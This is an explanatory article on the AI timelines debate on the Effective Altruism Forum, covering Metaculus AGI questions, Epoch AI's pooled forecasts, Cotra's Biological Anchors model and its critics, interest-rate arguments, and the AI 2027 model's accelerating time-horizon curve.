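# Forecasting and the AI timelines debate on the Effective Altruism Forum

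## The Forum and where its timeline numbers come from

The Effective Altruism Forum ("the Forum") is a public discussion site for effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where money and working hours do the most good. Anyone can register and post. Researchers share drafts, funders announce grants and prize contests, and amateurs with spreadsheets criticize both in detail. Since the late 2010s, one of their longest debates has been about AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a specified level of ability or effect.

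A post's karma is the total of readers' up and down votes, with votes from established users counting for more. Karma measures attention and approval, not accuracy. On the EA Forum's *AI forecasting* topic page, a 2023 post on why financial markets are not pricing in advanced AI within 30 years has 348 points, while a 2022 contest entry titled "AGI Isn't Close" has minus 8. Many entries are linkposts, which summarize a text on another site and link to it. *Literature review of TAI timelines* (Sevilla, 2023), for example, is a linkpost to a review by the research group Epoch AI.

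AI timelines matter to effective altruists because they choose causes by multiplying the good a project would do by the chance that it succeeds in time. A six-year programme to train AI safety researchers loses most of its value if AI transforms the world in four years. A quick fix for today's systems may be worth little if that change is thirty years away. For the same reason, Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, commissioned a set of AI forecasts in 2019. Prieto (2023) later scored them in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*.

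### How to read a timeline

Forecasters spread probability over many years because nobody can know the exact one. The median is the year by which a forecaster gives a 50% chance that the event has happened. The 80% interval runs from the year at which the forecast reaches 10% to the year at which it reaches 90%. When Samotsvety (2023), a forecasting group, pooled its members' views on artificial general intelligence (AGI), the 10% year was 2026, the median 2041 and the 90% year 2164. The median alone leaves out most of this information, including that the interval spans 138 years, 15 before the median and 123 after it. The later part is longer because there is no limit on how late AGI could arrive, whereas it can't arrive before the forecast is made.

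Forecasters also differ in which event they are predicting. AGI usually means AI that matches humans across most cognitive work, though each forecaster sets the threshold differently. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. It can be easier to reach than AGI, since machines that only complement human workers might qualify. Other forecasters ask when AI could replace 99% of today's fully remote jobs. That is more concrete, but the answer depends on how hard the last 1% is to automate.

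Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives an example of how much a question's wording matters. In 2022 the Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people spent four months debating and forecasting long-run risks. Eighty of them were superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy on shorter-run questions. In a survey afterwards, 78 superforecasters gave a median 13% chance of AGI by 2070, where AGI meant cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. The survey set a higher bar for transformative AI, defining it as a year in which world output grows by more than 15%, and the superforecasters gave that a 3.8% chance by 2070.

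Differences in wording still made forecasts hard to compare in 2026. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Can the AGI 2027 forecast be scored?") (Lee, 2026) compares the investor Nathan Benaich's prediction of "AGI 2027", which came with no definition, with the median forecast of 2050 from a June 2026 panel of experts and superforecasters. The panel used a strict test that required AI to beat the top tenth of experts on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. Some of the 23-year gap presumably reflects real disagreement, but it is impossible to tell how much while Benaich's forecast has no definition.

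The meaning of "short timelines" has changed. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, pointed out in a 2025 essay that before ChatGPT the phrase meant something like 10 to 20 years, soon enough that preparation should start. People with long timelines thought AGI was more than 30 years away and might not come this century. By 2025, people with short timelines were talking about two to five years, and many with long timelines expected human-level AI in 10 or 20. So someone who wrote in 2019 that they had short timelines may have held a view that a reader in 2025 would call long. The philosopher Toby Ord took up Toner's point on the Forum in March 2026.

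### Metaculus and its two AGI questions

The timeline number that Forum posts cite most readily comes from Metaculus, a website where thousands of volunteers forecast future events. Each question has a written test for what counts as the event. Users enter a probability, or a probability distribution for a date, and can revise it as news comes in. The site combines the entries into a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. A scoring system rewards users who turn out to be right, as The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* explains.

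Two of its questions supply most of the AGI dates. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, set the easier one, which people call "weak AGI". A single system must do four things:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award in a chatbot contest;
- score 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to;
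- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* well enough to explore all 24 rooms, on less than 100 hours of play.

The "strong" question, which dates from August 2020, requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges actively try to identify the machine. The system must also assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, average 90% on a broad set of expert questions with no subject below 75%, and solve 90% of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt. *When will the first general AI system be devised* also requires the system to be "unified", meaning integrated enough to explain its reasoning on the other tasks.

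These tests are odd proxies for what Forum readers care about. A system that could do every office job would fail the strong test if it could not build the car. A capable system might also go unrecognised because nobody tests it on an old Atari game under the right conditions.

In 2020 the pooled forecast put AGI about 50 years away. By February 2025 the forecast was down to about five years, with the median on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) at April 2030, based on 1,499 forecasters. The median then moved later, to June 2033 at the end of October 2025, and the copy on Longterm Wiki showed April 2033 in February 2026. By July 2026 it had moved earlier again, to 8 November 2030, the latest value available. The range Metaculus prints beside that date, March 2028 to October 2036, covers only the middle half of the distribution, so it is much narrower than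 an 80% interval would be.

The median on the weak question has moved differently. According to The Decoder, it was once January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the forecast made in early 2020. That month passed, and by July the median was September 2027. One missed median is little evidence of bad forecasting, since events should happen later than a good forecaster's median about half the time.

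### Epoch's review and the Samotsvety forecasts

In January 2023, Epoch AI sorted ten competing forecasts into model-based ones, which come from explicit calculations, and judgement-based ones, which reflect what a person or crowd believes after considering everything, including models. Eight staff members then weighted each forecast by how much they trusted it, and Epoch averaged their weights within each group.

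Among the models, Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model, which estimates the computing power AI would need by analogy with the brain and evolution, got a weight of 0.50. Tom Davidson's "semi-informative priors" model got 0.28. Davidson set aside the details of current AI, treated the field's history as a series of failed trials, and estimated how likely the next trial is to succeed. The other three models shared 0.22. Among the judgements, Samotsvety got 0.40, Metaculus 0.23, Cotra's personal forecast 0.17, a forecast by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy 0.12, and a 2022 survey of AI researchers 0.08. Individual staff members' weights differed a good deal, ranging from 0.14 to 0.40 for Metaculus.

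Epoch pooled the two groups by different rules. For models it took a weighted average of probabilities:

P(AI by year t) = w₁P₁(t) + w₂P₂(t) + … + wₙPₙ(t)

The reasoning is that the models start from different assumptions, so each weight can stand for the chance that one model's assumptions are right. For judgements it multiplied odds, where odds are p/(1 − p):

pooled odds = odds₁^w₁ × odds₂^w₂ × … × oddsₙ^wₙ

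This is the usual practice for combining forecasts from people who have already taken in the available evidence. The model-based pool had a median of 2089, and the judgement-based pool had a median of 2045. Epoch AI suggested that the people making judgement-based forecasts were relying on recent progress in machine learning, while models such as Davidson's assigned a lot of probability to dates centuries away. It also warned that the entries define AI differently and that the pooled model figure depends heavily on the weights and the method.

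The top-rated judgement came from Samotsvety, a small team whose members had done well on Metaculus and in forecasting contests. The team first published AI forecasts in September 2022, after a reader's question and, as Samotsvety (2022) recounts, a separate request from the FTX Foundation, a charity funded by a cryptocurrency exchange. It gave a 32% chance of AGI by late 2042. Epoch then asked for an update, and eight forecasters met on 21 January 2023. Their criterion for AGI was passing a Turing test with hostile judges, against a human in the top 5% for general knowledge who could consult experts. They gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030 and 63% by 2050.

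That is a big change for four months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. The members attributed it to more time spent on the arguments, hands-on use of the newest systems, and a shift away from base rates towards thinking through AI progress year by year. Their individual medians still ranged from 2034 to 2060. Samotsvety also acknowledged that its track record came mostly from questions on geopolitics and technology that resolved within 12 months, which is weak support for a forecast about 2050.

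### How far apart the forecasts were

Hadshar listed several of these numbers alongside the tournament's own. The table shows past forecasts, not current ones.

| Forecasters | Date of forecast | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, from Hadshar | 31 October 2022 | The philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | about 1% by 2030 |
| Samotsvety | 21 January 2023 | AI passes the hostile Turing test | 31% by 2030 |
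| Metaculus, from Hadshar | 31 October 2022 | Weak AGI | median 2028 |
| Metaculus, from Hadshar | 31 October 2022 | Strong AGI | median 2040 |

Those rows cover four different events, but forecasts also differed by 20 years on nearly the same question. The tournament also asked for the date of an "advanced AI", using a test that nearly copied the strong Metaculus question, with *Montezuma's Revenge* in place of the model car. The superforecasters' median was 2060, against 2040 on Metaculus on the same day. The median for the tournament's experts, only about two dozen on this question, was 2046.

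One team in the tournament attributed its disagreement to how members read history, with some projecting from the impressive models of the previous year or two and others pointing to some 75 years of optimistic predictions that had not come true. Recent evidence favours the first group. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. This does not settle the 1% forecast, which runs until 2030, but it is a reason not to treat superforecasters as neutral judges of the dispute.

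### Was Metaculus any good at forecasting AI?

The standard measure of accuracy for yes-or-no forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). A perfect score is 0, and answering 50% to every question gives a score of 0.25.

Charles Dillon, a volunteer at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, made an early attempt to measure the accuracy of AI forecasts in July 2021, using 64 resolved questions. Prieto sums up his result as weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. On 41 questions about whether some development would occur, the community's probabilities implied that 17 or 18 would, and 11 did. The Brier score was 0.203. Dillon also found that forecasters were overconfident on 16 numerical questions. Only two answers fell within the middle half of the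 forecast range, where about eight should have. Most of this evidence concerns short-term forecasts, since the typical yes-or-no question ran for 77 days.

In 2023 a critic on the Forum called Metaculus's AI forecasts "near chance". Peter Mühlbacher, Peter Scoblic and Will Aldred of Metaculus replied that May with a larger sample of 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 numerical ones. On the yes-or-no questions, the community forecast had a Brier score of 0.207, where lower is better. A second forecast, which gives more weight to users with good records and pushes the result away from 50%, scored 0.182. For the numerical questions, they averaged the Brier score over every possible cut-off. The community scored 0.096 on this measure, compared with 0.172 for a forecast that spread probability evenly over the allowed range.

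The forecasts beat chance, clearly on numeric questions and less clearly on yes-or-no questions. They were weaker than the site's forecasts on other subjects. A comment under *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* cites a community Brier score of 0.126 across all topics. AI questions may be harder to forecast. One Forum reader also pointed out that Metaculus staff were assessing their own employer's work.

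Prieto used forecasts that Open Philanthropy paid for, with prize money attached. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had a clear answer, and Metaculus had done only slightly better than chance. Forecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. The direction of the error depended on what the question measured, which seems to weaken Dillon's tentative suggestion of a general bias towards fast progress.

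None of this tests the AGI dates directly. Most of the questions that had resolved by 2023 were about events months or a couple of years away, and Metaculus staff conceded that a good record across them does not guarantee a good forecast on any particular question.

### The same few opinions, counted several times

Forecasts that point to roughly the same decade may not be independent, because forecasters sometimes defer to one another. Sam Clarke, who also surveyed Forum users about whose timelines they relied on, raised this worry in an October 2022 post, "When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to" (120 points on the EA Forum). Deferring is often sensible, since few people have months to spend on the question. But if A adopts B's number and C averages the two, a reader may count three opinions when all three numbers come from B.

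Averaging forecasts helps less when their errors are correlated. Suppose five forecasts are equally reliable and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.5. Averaging them reduces the error variance to 60% of a single forecast's, a smaller reduction than two independent forecasts would give. Five independent forecasts would reduce it to 20%.

Some forecasters borrowed from one another's timeline estimates. Hadshar documents that one tournament team wrote that "it may be wise to defer somewhat" to people such as Cotra and to the Metaculus community. The same team cited Karnofsky's numbers, which drew on Cotra's model and Davidson's. Some members of Samotsvety gave substantial weight to estimates like Davidson's. Eli Lifland, who took part in Samotsvety's exercise, later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario that became a reference point for short timelines.

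The problem is especially pronounced in Epoch AI's review. Cotra, Davidson and Karnofsky, who all worked at Open Philanthropy, together accounted for 78% of the weight among the models and 29% among the judgements. Cotra appears in both groups, and Epoch AI noticed that staff who trusted her model also tended to trust her personal forecast. If her model was wrong, many numbers that looked independent were wrong too.

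## The Biological Anchors report and what became of it

Many of those forecasts relied on one report about transformative AI (TAI), Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), which Forum users call Bio Anchors. The blogger Scott Alexander writes in *Biological Anchors* (2022) that Open Philanthropy asked Cotra to work out when human-level AI would arrive. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post that introduced her draft, Cotra warned that many of the inputs were still changing and asked readers not to share the key graphs on social media.

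The report became a standard starting point anyway. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, called it the best thing anyone had written about AI timelines and compared it to a climate model, although he thought it overestimated the computing power AI would need. By July 2022, there were enough reviews and rebuttals that *AI timelines by bio anchors* (Aldred, 2022) indexed them on the Forum.

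### How the model works

Cotra asked when an AI project could first afford to train a single model that would be transformative once many copies of it were running. This is a narrower question than when transformative AI will arrive. In an interview for AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she described this date as a proxy and said that transformative AI could come sooner or later.

Biological Anchors measures computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. Cotra first estimated how many FLOP it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020. She then projected how many FLOP a project could afford in each later year, and calculated the probability that this would be enough.

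The first step is the hard one because nobody had trained such a model. Cotra took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible, and asked how much computation it took to produce the brain. The answer depends on what counts as the brain's training, and each possible answer is an "anchor". In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander counts five anchors, but Cotra has six. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a 2022 summary by Anson Ho, gives the following medians and weights.

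| Anchor | What sets the training cost | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One human brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets useful feedback every 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | Brain-level processing, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback every 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
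| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback every 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The weights add up to 90%. Cotra kept the other 10% for the possibility that every anchor is much too low.

Two of the anchors come from counting operations directly. For evolution, Cotra assumed about 10²¹ creatures alive at any time, each computing about as much as a nematode worm. Alexander's 2026 review gives 10⁴⁵ FLOP for this anchor, 10,000 times Ho's figure. The raw figure for a human lifetime is about 10²⁷ FLOP. Cotra raised it to 10²⁸ and gave it little weight, partly because human inventions are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts.

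The neural network anchors, which together get 65% of the weight, use a formula:

training FLOP = F × H × KP^α

F is the computation the model performs per "subjective second", the time in which it takes in as much data as a person would in one second. Cotra put F at about 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the brain. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values in the network, which she put at about 3 × 10¹⁴. KP^α is the number of data points needed for training, where K and α come from measurements of how much more data larger networks need. H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. If training needs about one data point per parameter and H is 30 seconds, the formula gives 10¹⁶ × 30 × 3 × 10¹⁴, or roughly 10³² FLOP, the short-horizon median.

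Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and considered anything from one second to several years plausible. A model that handles customer service calls can learn mostly from the next few words, or at worst from calls lasting a few minutes. But natural selection may have shaped some human abilities through feedback that arrived once a generation, and training a machine to have them might require a horizon of years. H differs from METR's time horizon, which measures the length of task an AI can complete. Alexander treats the two as the same in his review when he rules out the short-horizon anchor because AI can already do tasks lasting seconds.

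For the second step, Cotra projected three trends from 2025 onwards:

- Spending on the largest training run starts at $1 billion and doubles every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.
- The price of computation halves every 2.5 years and levels off after about six orders of magnitude.
- Better algorithms halve the FLOP needed for a given result every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor.

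Together, these trends make the effective compute of the best training run grow about 2.5 times a year. In a simplified calculation, $1 billion bought 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 at the price Cotra assumed, and five years of better algorithms made that equivalent to about four times as much compute with 2020 algorithms. The medium-horizon anchor is 7.3 orders of magnitude higher, a gap that growth of 2.5 times a year would close in about 18 years, by 2043.

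Using the full range of possible requirements, Cotra estimated a 10% chance that the computation would be affordable by 2031, 18% by 2036, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100. Conservative inputs lowered the 2036 figure to 2%, and aggressive inputs raised it to 45%. Cotra rounded her own median to 2050. She thought the model gave too much probability to the next few years, because it left out obstacles such as regulation, and too little to later decades, when researchers would probably have found other routes.

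In August 2022 she moved her median to 2040. She attributed the change mainly to further thought and conversation, not to events.

### The objections and the replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, rejected the report's whole approach in December 2021. He argued that brains and computers work so differently that the amount of computation one needs is no guide to the amount the other needs. He also expected new methods that a steady rate of algorithmic progress could not represent. Alexander illustrates this with aeroplanes, which nobody could build in 1900 but people could build by 1920. If the existing way of building AI would take until the 2050s, researchers had decades to find a faster one, so Yudkowsky expected AI sooner.

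Holden Karnofsky replied that month in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), writing that most of the critique was aimed at assumptions about how AI would develop that Cotra had explicitly not made. In a separate Forum post, he argued that the method can only bound timelines. He reasoned that if brute-force training becomes affordable by some year, AI will probably have arrived by around then, through brute force or an easier route. He accepted that the report would not change the mind of someone who expected AI soon for other reasons.

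This defence is reasonable, but it limits how the report can be used, because a rough upper bound is not evidence against AI arriving in 2030. Epoch AI gave the report half the weight in its pool of models, even though that pool also covered the early years.

The two sides still disagree about how Yudkowsky's argument turned out. Alexander thinks no new paradigm has appeared and that progress has mostly followed measurable trends in computation, as Cotra assumed. He credits Yudkowsky with being right about the dates, since AI now looks likely well before the 2050s. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a LessWrong post from the same month, counters that test-time compute, where a model does more computation while answering, is the new paradigm. The post estimates that GPT-5 used at most about ten times the training computation of GPT-4, while earlier generations had each used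 about a hundred times more than the last. A commenter replied that the extra computation soon costs more than hiring people, so it can't replace larger training runs for long. The disagreement depends largely on what counts as a paradigm, which Yudkowsky did not define precisely enough to settle it. His claim that AI would come sooner than the report suggested is easier to judge and looks correct.

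*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence* also objects to the averaging. Combining several estimates helps when each is a noisy measurement of the same thing, but not when the process that produced them no longer tracks reality. The post cites as a sign of this that more than 90% of the evolution anchor's computation comes from nematodes. Alexander answers that the extreme anchors roughly cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the date. That shows the average was not sensitive to the extreme anchors, but the middle one could still be wrong.

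In *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, the economist David Roodman suggested a different fix, which was to merge the anchors into one model with two levels of training. One level is the training of a single network, like learning over a lifetime. The other is the search for good designs, which evolution did for brains and researchers do for AI. A Forum commenter preferred Cotra's version, arguing that the anchors are competing guesses about what the first affordable transformative AI will look like, so each should have its own probability.

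In *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, Nuño Sempere raised the narrower objection that Cotra counted the computation inside animals' nervous systems but not the computation needed to simulate their environment. Including it could add many orders of magnitude, so the evolution anchor might not be the upper limit that some readers took it for. When commenters pointed to passages where Cotra discusses the environment, Sempere conceded that the report might not be at fault, but he was still unhappy with using the anchor as a limit. The objection has little effect on the forecast, because the anchor has a 10% weight and a requirement so high that it contributes little before mid-century. Even if that requirement could never be met, the 78% chance by 2100 would fall by at most ten percentage points, and the probabilities for early years would hardly change.

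Marius Hobbhahn, now at the safety organisation Apollo Research, made the criticism that has held up best. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), he argued that Cotra's model was overconfident because it used single numbers instead of ranges for important inputs, including the rate of algorithmic progress. He also thought algorithms were improving faster than she assumed. He considered transformative AI most likely to arrive between 2025 and 2040, and his median was 2036. Cotra's move to 2040 had closed most of the gap between their forecasts, but Hobbhahn wrote that his objections applied to her new forecast as well.

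Other forecasters expected slower progress than Cotra's inputs assumed. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*, another of Hadshar's posts with the Forecasting Research Institute, compares her inputs with those of the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament. It finds that Cotra's estimate for the cost of the largest training run by 2025 was slightly too high and the superforecasters' was much too low.

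### Checking the inputs against the data

The most detailed check came through a successor to Cotra's model, which Tom Davidson published in January 2023. It kept her way of estimating the computation required and added a feedback loop, in which AI that can do some of the work of AI research speeds up the rest. Its central quantity is effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Davidson estimated that AI able to do all economic tasks would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them. He expected the world to cross that gap in about three years, as Alexander explained in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*.

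John Crox compared Davidson's inputs with Epoch AI's measurements in February 2025, and Alexander used the comparison a year later to explain why the Bio Anchors forecast was wrong. According to Alexander, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7. He says they were close on spending and hardware prices, but expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year when the true figure was 200%.

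Crox's own numbers differ from Alexander's. *Takeoff speeds update* (Crox, 2025) gives growth of about 12 times a year, against the 2.5 expected by Davidson, not Cotra. Alexander also gives 3.6 as the measured yearly growth in physical computation, before any gain from algorithms, so he may have used the same number for two different things. Their figures for algorithms do match. Crox puts the improvement in algorithms at about threefold a year (200%), against Davidson's 30%.

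The discrepancy affects how much of the error is attributed to algorithms. By Alexander's figures, the forecast for algorithms was too low by a factor of 2.3 a year, and the forecast for everything else by a factor of only about 1.3. By Crox's figures, Davidson expected physical computation to grow by a factor of about 1.9 a year, but it grew by a factor of four to five, an error about as large as the one on algorithms.

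Alexander's diagnosis seems right for Cotra, though. She expected spending to rise steeply until 2025 and then slow down, and her figure for 2025 was, if anything, too high. She assumed a $1 billion training run that year, while Crox, in a comment under Alexander's post, cites an Epoch estimate of $400 million for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025.

Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress came mainly from one paper. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown had measured how much computation six image-recognition systems from 2012 to 2019 each needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 system. The requirement fell 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate for transformative models. She reasoned that researchers had been working directly on the image-recognition benchmark but could not yet work directly on training a transformative model, which might also need progress on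 several problems at once.

Cotra acknowledged that her estimate of algorithmic progress was weak, writing that she had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. The blogger Nostalgebraist cited that admission in 2022, while arguing that the whole report depended on the assumption that hardware would keep getting cheaper. According to Alexander, later research found that measured progress varies about tenfold between easy tasks and hard ones. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task, so the paper underestimated progress at the frontier. Cotra's 2022 update did not correct this. A commenter under Alexander's review noted that the update made about five changes that shortened her timeline, none of them a simple increase in the rate of algorithmic progress.

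Alexander also writes that putting Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model moves AGI to 2030, but Crox needed a second change to reach that date. Epoch's data alone moved full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. Crox then estimated that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and inferred that full automation would need only 2 × 10³² effective FLOP instead of 10³⁶. On its own, that change moved the date to 2032. Both changes together gave late 2028, and the mean of his scenarios was 2030. He called the second change more debatable because the 2.5% is hard to measure. Lowering the compute requirement also moved the date further than correcting the growth rates did, which is a problem for Alexander's view that the choice of anchor matters little.

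### What one input does to the date

A short calculation shows why the growth rate matters so much. Suppose AI needs 12 orders of magnitude more effective compute than the best current system has, which is roughly the gap in Alexander's account of Davidson's model. If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, the wait is:

years = 12 / log₁₀(g)

| Yearly growth (g) | Where the rate comes from | Years |
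|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | Expected, according to Crox | 30.2 |
| 3.6 | Expected, according to Alexander | 21.6 |
| 8.3 | Alexander's expected rate, with only algorithms corrected | 13.1 |
| 10.7 | Measured, according to Alexander | 11.7 |
| 12 | Measured, according to Crox | 11.1 |

This simplification assumes a single known threshold and constant growth, with no speed-up from AI doing research and no slowdown when money or electricity runs short. Crox expects growth in physical computation to become hard to sustain around 2030.

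On Alexander's figures, correcting the rate of algorithmic progress closes 8.5 years of the 9.9-year gap between the expected wait and the measured one. Cotra's decision to slow the published rate explains less than half of that. The larger problem was relying on a measurement from an easy task. If she had used the 68% a year that Hernandez and Brown found, the wait would still have been about 18 years.

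The rate of algorithmic progress is still in dispute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026, lists three estimates in which the computation needed for a given result halves every six to eight months, an improvement of roughly three to four times a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16 to 60 times a year for 2023 to 2025, including gains from later stages of training. With physical computation growing 3.6 times a year, even the bottom of that range would cut the wait for 12 orders of magnitude to under seven years. But MIRI measured how quickly the computation needed to match an existing AI ability falls, and progress at the frontier may be slower.

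## The dispute over short timelines

Karnofsky defended Cotra's model as a rough upper bound, which left open whether AI might transform the world within ten years. Forum writers looked for evidence in bond prices, the length of tasks AI can complete, surveys of researchers and AI companies' revenue.

### Interest rates

In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in "AGI and the EMH" that investors did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect all public information. Their evidence was the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation. A standard formula in economics links it to growth and impatience:

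r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is expected economic growth. ρ measures impatience, including the chance of dying before you can spend your savings, and σ measures how much people want to spend evenly over time. Safe AI would raise g, and deadly AI would raise ρ. People who expect to be rich soon or to die soon have little reason to save, so lenders become scarce and the rate goes up. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, a jump in growth from 2% to 30% would take the real rate from 3% to 31%.

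The 30-year real rate in the United States was 1.6% at the end of 2022. The three economists put a smoothed version of Cotra's 2022 probabilities into a simple model, assuming a 15% chance that transformative AI would kill everyone and 30% yearly growth if it did not. The model's 30-year rate was 2.8% with no chance of transformative AI and 5.9% on Cotra's timeline. A 50% chance by 2032 added 6.5 percentage points, and a 50% chance by 2027 added 13. Increasing the chance of extinction from 0 to 100% raised the rate on Cotra's timeline only from 5.8% to 6.3%, so the argument hardly depends on whether AI is safe.

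Chow and colleagues concluded that either timelines were longer than many Forum users believed or investors were badly wrong. Anyone who thought investors were wrong could bet against government bonds, or borrow cheaply and spend the money on AI safety.

A Forum reply in April 2023 accepted the assumptions about AI but rejected the conclusion. It argued that if AI will soon make money useless, through extinction or abundance, an investor who knows this gains nothing from a bet that pays off afterwards. The bet is worth making only if rates rise well before AI arrives. For that to happen, something like tens of millions of people would have to start saving less, because even the richest investors can't spend enough to affect the world's supply of capital. On this view, interest rates reflect the expectations of well-off savers more than those of the best-informed traders.

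The original post had partly anticipated this. Borrowing to spend now makes sense for someone who expects AI soon, even if the market never corrects. But the reply's point about scale applies here too, since a few borrowers would not move the rate.

A commenter who knew many investors raised a different objection to the reply. The commenter said that investors who expected AI soon were already betting on it through AI stocks, because they gave some weight to futures in which property still matters, while most of the investors who set bond prices didn't expect AGI soon. The reply's author agreed, and said the argument was only meant to hold under the original post's narrow assumptions. So low rates in 2022 probably did reflect what most investors believed, but how much a Forum reader should have deferred to them depends on how much thought bond investors had given to AI.

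Rates have since gone up. Axios' *The great rate reset* (2026) put the 30-year real yield at 2.97% in July 2026, the highest since the United States reintroduced the bond in 2010. By the rule of thumb in the 2023 post, a rise of 1.4 points would cut the price of a fund of long inflation-linked bonds by about 28%, so the recommended bet would have done well. The reason for the rise is less clear. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, reports that analysts pointed to heavy borrowing by AI companies and governments, expected central bank rate rises and solid growth. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. Borrowing to build data centres does raise rates, but the 2023 argument was that rates would rise because people would save less.

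More direct evidence shows the opposite effect. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined US bond yields around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls came mainly around releases that were followed by an earlier Metaculus forecast for AGI. Under a standard model like the one behind the formula, the falls imply that good news about AI made investors expect slower consumption growth, or a lower chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction or unlimited abundance.

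Another explanation is that the formula leaves out inequality. If AI enriches shareholders and threatens everyone else's wages, worried households may buy more safe bonds and push yields down. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model of this kind by Caleb Maresca, in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the risk-free rate falls to near zero. The 2023 post played down the role of inequality, arguing that growth of 30% a year could not happen without benefiting the whole economy. If economists can't agree on whether AI raises or lowers rates, a low rate is weak evidence for long timelines. Andrews and Farboodi say their data can't show which explanation is right.

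### AI 2027 and the accelerating curve

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project, tells a month-by-month story in which AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027. A separate timeline model supported the dates. One of its methods was to extrapolate measurements by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do.

METR gives AI systems a set of mostly software tasks and records how long human experts need for each one. It then estimates each system's time horizon, the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. A system with a one-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes an expert an hour, however long the system itself takes.

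The horizon had been doubling at a fairly regular pace, but the timeline model allowed for the doublings to get faster. One argument for this is that a person who can manage a one-year project needs few new skills to manage a two-year one, so later doublings may be easier. Another is that if AI ever matches people on tasks of every length, its horizon becomes unlimited on some definite date, which steady doubling can never produce.

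In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous Forum writer, published a long critique of the model, with the accelerating curve as a main target. The objection is easiest to see with some arithmetic. Suppose the first doubling takes d months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for all future doublings is:

d + 0.9d + 0.81d + … = d / (1 − 0.9) = 10d

If each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into ten times the length of the first. If the first takes four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. The result is sensitive to the rate of shrinkage, with a limit of 80 months at 5% and 20 months at 20%.

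| Starting horizon | Horizon to reach | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | One working year (2,000 hours) | 44 months | 27 months |
| One hour | 1,000 working years | 84 months | 36 months |
| One second | One working year | 91 months | 36 months |
| Any | Unlimited | Never | 40 months |

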